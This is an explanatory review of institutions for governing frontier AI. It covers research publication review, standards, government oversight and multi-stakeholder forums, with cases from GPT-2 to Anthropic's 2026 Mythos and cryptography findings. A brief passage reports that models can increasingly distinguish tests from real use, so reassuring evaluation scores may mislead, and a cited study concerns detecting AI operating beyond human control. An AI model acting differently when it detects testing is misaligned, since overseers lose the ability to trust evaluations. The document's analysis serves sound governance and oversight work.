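# Institutions for governing advanced AI: research review, standards bodies, government oversight and multi-stakeholder forums

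## What does it take to govern advanced AI, and which institutions try?

AI governance covers the rules, checks and institutions through which a society influences how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. A narrower branch deals with the most capable general-purpose models, which write software, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Four kinds of institution try to keep them safe: reviewers who assess sensitive research before publication, bodies that write technical standards, government overseers, and forums where companies, governments, researchers and civil society meet.

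A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, but definitions differ. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion), including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, also defines the term by capability, and includes robots and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) built on such models.

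A threshold based on the computing power used in training is practical because a company can work out before training whether the law will apply to it. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can now get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which does not count towards the training total.

### A model's life

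AI development begins with research, some of which is dual-use, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A laboratory has to decide whether and how to publish such research. To make a model, developers collect and filter text, images and other data, then train a base model on them for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They refine the base model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers, test it, and repeat these steps until the results meet their specification. Engineers then combine it with other software. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

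A company's own staff may use a model well before any customer does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) calls this internal deployment and describes its governance as apparently absent. It matters because, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research itself, with limited outside oversight. California now requires large developers to send its emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The public cannot request those summaries.

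A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own servers and selling access, by giving a few customers access first and adding more while it watches the effects (staged release), or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, for anyone to download. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies have become more open about these external releases, but outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal ones. Published weights are the hardest to govern after release, since anyone can copy and modify them without the developer's knowledge.

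Developers retrain models after release, connect them to new tools and alter their safeguards, so an audit that was accurate when signed can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. SB 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a change is substantial.

### Why a developer's own incentives may yield too little safety

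Companies have their own reasons to build safe products, since faulty ones lose customers and bring lawsuits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found far less evidence that incentives are distorted for product accidents and small, frequent harms than for catastrophes. The argument for outside governance therefore rests mainly on rare, very large harms and on harm to people who aren't customers.

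Suppose one more month of testing would cost a developer $10 million and avert $30 million of expected harm. If the company would bear only $5 million of that harm, through damages and lost sales, it is better off skipping the test, even though testing would leave society $20 million better off. Economists call the other $25 million of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. The harm to victims of nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images is also an externality. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, gives an extreme example in which a developer whose AI could automate the whole economy stands to earn trillions of dollars but would face no liability if the same AI caused human extinction.

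Suppose that courts raise the company's share of the averted harm to $12 million. Testing then leaves the company $2 million better off, unless the month's delay loses it $8 million of sales to a rival that did not wait. If every developer waited, no sales would move and each would gain by testing, but none can be sure that the others will wait. The same problem applies to reputation. An AI accident comparable to the 1979 reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry, and the company that caused it would bear only part of that damage. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether these measures work in the long run. They also say that governments face similar pressure when they suspect that other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

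Customers might pay extra for the tested model if they could recognise it, but they mostly cannot, because only the developer knows what data went into the model, what safety problems came up and how it did on internal tests. A rival that skipped the month of testing can make the same safety claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares this with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot observe quality will not pay for it. Audits and certificates help because they are hard to fake. But the same work argues that where the harm to outsiders is large and the gap in knowledge deep, disclosure will not fix the developer's incentives and liability rules have to. Whether liability law can do this is unclear, since victims struggle to trace a harm to a design choice and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms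 that build on its model and the users.

Publishing everything would not close the gap either. Some secrecy protects trade secrets or keeps dangerous details from criminals, and developers themselves cannot reliably predict what a new model will do or explain why it did it. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

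Outside bodies also fail in their own ways. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists four dangers, partly drawn from finance: companies may get the regulator to serve their interests (regulatory capture), the state may abuse its powers, compliance may cost so much that only the largest laboratories can afford it, and strict rules may slow useful research or push it underground. Some market-minded writers prefer to start from voluntary rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono called the self-regulatory pledge that companies made at the White House that autumn "in many ways a positive step", but said it left questions open. The incentive argument shows where private decisions are likely to go wrong, but whether a given institution improves on them depends on how it works.

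### Four kinds of institution

Research review committees inside laboratories, universities, funders and journals examine results before they are made public and may advise researchers to publish, cut, delay or withhold them. In standards bodies, experts agree on written specifications for a product, process or test. Government oversight includes regulators with legal powers and AI safety institutes, which are technical bodies that test models but usually cannot impose penalties. Multi-stakeholder initiatives bring together companies, governments, researchers and civil society. The *International AI Safety Report* came out of such a process. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and companies and civil society groups reviewed the draft. Bengio and colleagues kept full control of the text and made no policy recommendations.

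| | Where in a model's life it acts | What it can see | What it can compel | Who usually pays | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research review | Research, before publication | The draft and whatever the researchers hand over | Changes, delay or refusal, within its own organisation or journal only | The host organisation, funder or publisher | The same host |
| Standards bodies | Any stage, through written specifications | What member experts bring; seldom the models themselves | Nothing, unless a law, contract or buyer requires the standard | Members' fees and sales of standards; sometimes governments | Their members |
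| Government oversight | Mostly release and afterwards; increasingly internal use | What the law makes developers report, and what they share by agreement | Regulators: reports, corrections, fines, in some places withdrawal of a model. Safety institutes: usually nothing | Taxpayers, sometimes fees from industry | Ministers, legislatures and courts |
| Multi-stakeholder initiatives | Around the whole life, through shared evidence and principles | Public information and what participants volunteer | Nothing beyond peer pressure | Host governments, companies and foundations | Their participants |

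The same type of institution rarely has both detailed knowledge of AI projects and the power to bind developers. Reviewers inside a laboratory may know a project in detail but cannot bind other laboratories, while a regulator can bind every developer in its territory but often learns of a model only when the company reports it. Some bodies also combine features of several types. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Private auditors fit no single type, because a developer may hire them, a standard may set their criteria, and a law may require their report.

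### Promises, standards, evaluations, audits and laws

People often confuse these five words. The differences are easier to see with one example, the worry that a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon.

A developer's public promise to test for this before release is a voluntary commitment. Breaking it may damage the company's reputation, but no regulator or court can enforce the promise itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed such commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes their force accurately.

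A standard would specify how to run the test, such as which tasks to include and who should score the answers. It too is voluntary until a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. A reassuring score is weaker evidence than it looks, because models can increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. Bengio and colleagues also warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low.

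An audit is wider. An independent examiner asks whether the company ran the test it says it ran, whether the result supports the conclusion, and whether managers acted on it. Brundage and colleagues want such auditors to see non-public material, including internal records and staff interviews, and to look at the organisation as well as the model. (Some writers also count a company's internal reviews as audits, but those lack the independence that gives an audit its value to outsiders.)

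California's SB 53 makes a voluntary practice legally binding. Its drafters observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also forbids materially false statements about compliance. Violations carry civil penalties, but developers still decide most of what their frameworks contain.

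### Six tests for an overseer

Bodies this different are hard to rank on one scale, but the same six questions apply to all of them.

A body that governs advanced AI first needs access to information, and it matters whether it has a right to that access or depends on developers to invite it. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described outside access to frontier models as something each company grants at its discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Invited testers can still be useful. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

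Governing advanced AI also takes expertise. The people able to test frontier models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work for private companies, and the science is unsettled. The World Internet Conference looked at public evidence from 24 countries up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. This suggests that setting up an office is easier than staffing it with people who can examine a model. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

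Independence depends partly on funding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators is securities issuers paying the agencies that rated them before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, and concluded that lasting funding from outside the industry would do more than any other structural change. Career moves can also compromise independence, so Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms. Independence from the government of the day is a separate problem, since a ministry can redirect or close a body it funds.

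Authority means the power to demand information, require a change or stop a release, and a body may hold only one of these powers. For example, a Californian developer must publish its report no later than the day it releases a model, but does not need permission to release it.

Legislatures do worst on speed. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A company's own reviewers can act in an afternoon, but they are less independent.

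Finally, legitimacy depends on who had a say and whose worries count. Allied governments may hesitate to accept standards from an American body that American companies fund. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the public would not trust an overseer that measured what companies and security agencies fear but left out jobs, privacy and inequality. Giving more people a say takes time, so a legitimate body will often be slow.

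## What should a review weigh before sensitive AI research is published?

Research review acts earlier in a model's life than the other kinds of institution. When a team has a dual-use result, reviewers ask whether publishing it would help people who want to cause harm more than people trying to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a test for this a year after OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2. They count only publication's effect on deliberate misuse. Openness also brings economic growth and scientific progress, so a result could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

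### What publication adds for each side

Publishing research helps attackers less if they would have discovered the same things themselves or learned them from one another. It also helps them less if they cannot use what they read. Some papers contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useful only to attackers with a lot of money and skill. Defensive research can help attackers too, since the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

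Publishing a difficult result most helps attackers who can apply it but could not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". The least skilled attackers can't apply the result, and the most skilled may not need to read about it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the team releases. An idea helps skilled attackers who had not thought of it, working code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who could not afford the training. Reviewers who pass or fail a project as a whole miss these differences.

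The benefit to defenders, too, depends on what they already knew and what they can use. A warning is worth little if the danger was obvious. The benefit also depends on how many people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every user at once, but locks have to be dealt with building by building. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such flaws was normal.

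Sometimes no good defence exists. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

### Why software's habits may not suit AI

Disclosing software flaws usually works well because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. Researchers who favoured open publication of AI models borrowed this reasoning, but Shevlane and Dafoe think they relied on it too heavily.

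Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits human habits, which nobody can patch. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice. Warning everyone to stop trusting voices would make people distrust real ones as well.

Automatic detection helps only partly. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a system to detect its articles. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting fake voices on the telephone might require monitoring ordinary calls. Defenders are also often large technology companies whose many AI researchers are likely to reach a paper's insight without reading it.

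Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They reason from examples rather than a count of cases, and the examples are mostly fake text and fake voices, which were the worries in 2019. Under the same framework, publishing a method that makes models better at finding software flaws might not harm security, because programmers can repair the flaws. Reviewers therefore learn more by asking who would have to repair the damage, and how, than by asking whether a paper is about AI.

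### The choices between full publication and secrecy

In *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies, researchers and civil society groups, listed options for releasing sensitive research. A team can delay until defences are in place, announce a date in advance, release in stages, or wait for an event such as another group nearing the same result. It can publish the paper without the code, a small model without the large one, or enough data to check the result but not to reproduce the system. It can also remove the dangerous details, share the work only with vetted researchers, or let people use a model over the internet without giving them the weights. It can warn those at risk before telling anyone else.

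Withholding parts of a system, restricting access and giving early warning can all fail. The Partnership imagines a student who rebuilds a withheld system from the parts its researchers thought safe to publish. Restricting access requires someone to decide who is trustworthy, which takes time and invites complaints of gatekeeping. Early warning works when a particular company can fix the problem, but realistic fake video exploits the limits of human eyesight, so it is unclear whom to warn. Looking for the right people may also reveal that the technique exists.

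Researchers can also lose credit for a discovery if publication is delayed. The Partnership suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the finished paper. They can use it later to prove what they had written, and it doesn't reveal the paper's contents in the meantime.

### Who should do the reviewing

Authors understand their own work best, but few have training in risk assessment. Employers can see unpublished details and change a project early, but they also have commercial reasons to publish quickly, or to keep an advance secret while claiming to be cautious. Funders can set conditions before work starts, although a team whose grant demands full openness can't withhold a danger it discovers halfway through without breaking the grant's terms. Conferences and journals provide outside judgement, but only late in a project, and authors can post their work online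 without them. A state can forbid publication. The United States treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, a policy that critics think may be unconstitutional.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) divides the work among three of these groups in six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report what is new in a paper, why they did the work, what consequences they foresee and how much computing they used.
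2. Researchers should make talking about consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders should review consequences early, while plans can still change.
4. Research leaders should commend people who point out possible harms.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, to decide whether and how to publish risky papers.

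The computing figure helps reviewers estimate what it would cost an attacker to repeat the work. The last two recommendations are separate because authors would leave out the worst dangers if their own list could get the paper rejected. A published list might also give criminals ideas, so the Partnership suggests that authors could submit parts of it to reviewers only.

The Partnership drew these proposals from workshops and comparisons with other fields, and presents them as a first step whose effects nobody yet knows. It warns that a completed review may create a false sense of security, because even careful people will miss some consequences. A year later, *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, 2022) still described ethics review at AI conferences and journals as experimental.

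### Bird flu and software flaws

As Srikumar recounts, the anthrax attacks of 2001 led the United States to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which gave biology a standing adviser on such questions long before AI had one. The board's best-known case began in 2011, when a team in the Netherlands and another in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Supporters of publication said health workers needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, while opponents feared that someone would use the methods to start a pandemic.

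In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, which would go to scientists with a good reason to have them. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. The teams revised their papers, the board changed its mind in March, and both journals published in full that year. The Partnership on AI notes that the reversal left it unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice. The Dutch government, by contrast, had legal power and made the Dutch team obtain an export licence before sending out the final manuscript.

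Software researchers settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker first and the public later. When makers chose the timetable, many repairs took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software. So the team set a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish the flaw whether or not a repair existed. From 2021, if the maker met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days after the repair so that users could install it. By July 2025 it had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 without a repair. It made rare exceptions, such as allowing 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

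A software maker knows that it has to fix the flaw and when the flaw will be made public. In the bird flu case, the board could ask for details to stay secret, but nobody had a comparable fix to develop or a set date for releasing them.

### When a delay is worth its cost

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner where AI researchers played the review panel of an imaginary company. Each group had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a model that generates video. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley wrote in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that refusing to publish may only delay similar work by a few months or years, because other laboratories are making the same progress. They suggested that reviewers consider how defenders could use that delay. Some participants doubted that a large project would stay secret even that long.

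An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh a delay in publication. Suppose a laboratory discovers a cheap way to fool the identity checks that banks use. Once attackers know the method, they would steal $4 million a month until the banks have new checks, which take six months to build. Publication would also bring $1 million a month in benefits, because other researchers could build on the work. The laboratory warns the banks privately today.

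If it also publishes today, attackers steal $24 million before the new checks are ready. If it waits six months, they steal nothing but society loses $6 million in benefits, so the delay saves a net $18 million. Waiting a seventh month would cost another $1 million and prevent no theft.

But attackers may discover the method on their own. If they do so after two months, delaying publication prevents only two months of theft, or $8 million. A delay therefore helps only until the defences are ready or attackers discover the method, whichever comes first.

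| Attackers rediscover the method after | Useful delay | Net gain if the laboratory waits that long | Net gain if it waits six months regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | $18 million | $18 million |
| 2 months | 2 months | $6 million | $2 million |
| 1 month | 1 month | $3 million | Loss of $2 million |

All of this depends on the private warning. If the laboratory had waited six months without telling the banks, the banks would have started work only on publication day. Attackers would have stolen the same $24 million, only later, and society would also have lost $6 million in benefits.

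The table also simplifies, because a delay keeps some of its value after one gang rediscovers the method. That gang does less damage alone than every gang would after reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about governments, noting that a well-funded state may be able to repeat a result that many other wrongdoers cannot. But a laboratory rarely knows when attackers have caught up, which is a reason to set a short deadline in advance.

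AI is moving software flaws towards the bottom row. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, found that researchers using AI often report the same flaw on the same day. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* therefore tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* (2026) reports that the private security list received two or three reports a week two years earlier and five to ten a day by March. Finders should still not post the code that triggers the flaw, though maintainers can ask for it privately.

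Google's Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unrepaired flaw gave attackers little, since turning a report into a working attack took much more work. AI has weakened that argument. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a new policy for the team in November and wrote that attackers can now work out a flaw almost as soon as they see the repair. Waiting an extra 30 days after a repair to publish had therefore become pointless, and possibly harmful, because it gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the flaw has been repaired, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. The period will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic's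 *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

Not everyone concludes that secrecy is finished. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed must not override a process built on human judgement and trust. Shorter deadlines also don't speed up repairs by themselves. In the example, if attackers catch up after one month and the banks still need six, attackers steal at least $20 million whatever the laboratory decides about publication, and only faster defences would reduce that loss.

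Applying a 30-day rule to all AI research would be a mistake. Anyone can download the Linux code and search it with the same tools, so duplicate discoveries are likely. A result that needed a rare dataset or months of expensive training should take longer to repeat. Reviewers have to estimate the time to rediscovery case by case, and they may be badly wrong.

### Small laboratories, outside scrutiny and rivals

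Critics of review worry that it favours large laboratories. A big company can employ reviewers, but a small university group may have to wait for volunteers. If access to sensitive work depends on trust, established institutions will also tend to get it first. The Partnership on AI proposes clearing low-risk papers quickly and offering difficult cases a shared pool of experts bound by confidentiality agreements. This would help, but someone would have to pay for it, because peer reviewers in AI already have too much to do and outside experts may have no employer to cover their time.

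Withholding code or models also makes it harder for others to check a result, find its dangers and develop defences. Companies can cite safety when they are really protecting valuable technology, and the Partnership acknowledges that outsiders struggle to tell the difference. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account. Defenders of review reply that restrictions should be rare, and that vetted researchers can still examine withheld work. This is convincing only if the laboratory doesn't choose all of those researchers itself. A public date for release or reconsideration would also help, because a company that was merely protecting its technology would have to explain each extension.

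The hardest objection concerns rivals. A laboratory that waits cannot make its competitors wait, and one of them may launch a similar system before any defences exist. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should ignore the excuse that someone else will publish soon, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory relies on the excuse, all of them publish, including those that would have preferred to wait. (Rediscovery by attackers is different, because no publication rule restrains them.)

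This is sound ethics, but it does not stop a competitor who rejects the rule, and defenders who rely on everyone's restraint will be unprepared. Reviewers can decide on publication as if others would follow the same rule, but still warn defenders in case someone breaks it. The researchers at the 2019 dinner were divided. In an informal survey of 20, some thought openness best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricts publication at all, laboratories should follow common rules rather than each write their own.

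## What has happened when AI research was reviewed or held back?

A month before that dinner, OpenAI had faced the same choice with a real model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text more fluently than earlier programs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but held back the full 1.5-billion-weight model. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), it explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk. OpenAI made this decision itself, without needing anyone else's approval.

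OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and shared the model with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news articles generated by different versions. The full model's articles averaged 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version's averaged 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little danger. It also reported that a detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

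Nobody knows whether those nine months prevented any harm. Two young researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so a comparable model was available before OpenAI had finished its release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. But the delay let outsiders measure things OpenAI could only guess at in February, such as how much more convincing the larger versions were. Staged release remained in use after much more capable models surpassed GPT-2.

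### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Partnership on AI named the GPT-2 release among recent pilots in responsible publication. Another was a 2020 requirement by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, that every paper include a broader impact statement. Authors had to discuss ethical questions and possible consequences for society, good and bad, or state that this did not apply to their work.

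Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analyzed 300 of these statements by theme. They noted whether authors expected good or bad effects, how specific and certain the authors were, which subjects came up (such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment) and what remedies the authors recommended. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers and compared them by country, type of employer and field. They concluded that authors need clear guidance on what to write and a reason to take such a requirement seriously, and that the field should discuss the results openly.

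Both studies examined what researchers wrote, which is weak evidence of what they did. A researcher can write a thoughtful paragraph about surveillance without changing the project. In its workshops, Partnership on AI met researchers who felt responsible for the effects of their work but were confused about what to do, and others who thought those effects were not their concern. It also pointed out that papers on similar techniques share many of their consequences. For instance, any paper that makes facial recognition more accurate risks helping questionable surveillance, so writing a separate statement for each paper may add little once one good statement exists.

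NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and adopted a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors answer 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. Most concern whether others can check and repeat the work. One covers whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society, and another covers what safeguards the authors have put in place if they are releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The organisers reject papers that omit the checklist, but a "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to separate ethics reviewers. The checklist is easier than an essay to complete and to compare across papers, but authors still fill it in after finishing the research.

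### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review worked with a large AI grant programme at the university to review projects at the start. The programme would not release money for a project until the researchers had completed the review. Existing ethics boards did not fill this role because they protect the people who take part in an experiment and mostly do not consider harm to anyone else.

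Applicants first wrote a short statement of the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statement and could comment and ask for changes before approving the plan. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, dual use, and datasets that represented some groups badly.

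Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who ran the scheme, surveyed and interviewed the researchers for *Ethics and Society Review*. All 26 who answered the survey were willing to go through the process again, and 15 (58 per cent) felt that it had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent.

This is better evidence than NeurIPS produced, because it concerns changes to projects. But it covers one university and one year, and relies on what researchers said about a process that controlled their funding. It is also weak evidence about commercial laboratories, which do not apply to a university for grants. A company could copy the method by withholding computing time from a project until a panel approved it, but the panel would work for the company whose project it was judging.

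### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on grounds that were easier to test than OpenAI's had been. The company said the model was much better than earlier ones at breaking into computer systems, so it gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. This programme, called Project Glasswing, included about 200 firms by June, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

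OpenAI first released weaker versions of GPT-2 to the public, whereas Anthropic first gave the strong version of Mythos to defenders, which makes better use of a delay when programmers can fix the danger. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear practical gain in discovering them. The jump in exploitation partly supports Anthropic's decision, since that is the ability attackers need most, but the uncertainty about discovery makes the benefit to the 200 firms harder to judge.

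Anthropic chose the firms in the programme. Firms outside it had to wait for fixes to arrive in the software they bought, and a small company that wrote its own software got no head start.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Mythos itself stayed with vetted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the technology. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Anthropic said it would have to cut off every customer to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* says the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model itself. Officials gave little public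 evidence for the order. Anthropic said that they named no specific concern in their letter, and that it had been told only verbally about a possible way around one of Fable 5's safeguards.

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), had privately told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. This happened in an authorised test, and Warner cited it to argue for compulsory testing before release. Social media users left out that context, and the story spread as a hack of the agency. Warner's account is itself based on his memory of a private conversation.

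OpenAI did something similar in September. It announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Many researchers had mocked staged release in 2019, but by then it had become an ordinary way to launch a powerful model.

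### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time but a large quantum computer could. No such machine exists yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published "post-quantum" replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

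Cryptographers normally publish attacks on each other's designs, because they come to trust a design when attempts to break it fail. Anthropic followed this custom in July by publishing two weaknesses its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One was in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other was in a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

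Other results stayed private. From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work. Anthropic had been on hold since October, and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

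On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. An internal Claude model had found a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and had proved results that support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The proofs are written in Lean, so a computer can check them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, wrote in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption. On 3 December NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

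The unpublished findings caused more alarm. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Eight large technology companies backed the call. On the same day the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and shares in security companies rose sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was.

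People also confused the two sets of findings. The published attack concerned the new standards, while the unpublished weaknesses were in some of the old ones, so anyone who mixed them up might conclude that upgrading was pointless. Neither the companies nor the government said which systems had the unpublished weaknesses, or whether the discoveries broke them or only made them less secure than experts had assumed. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, described how people without these details speculated about increasingly dire outcomes, including fears that banks had days or weeks left.

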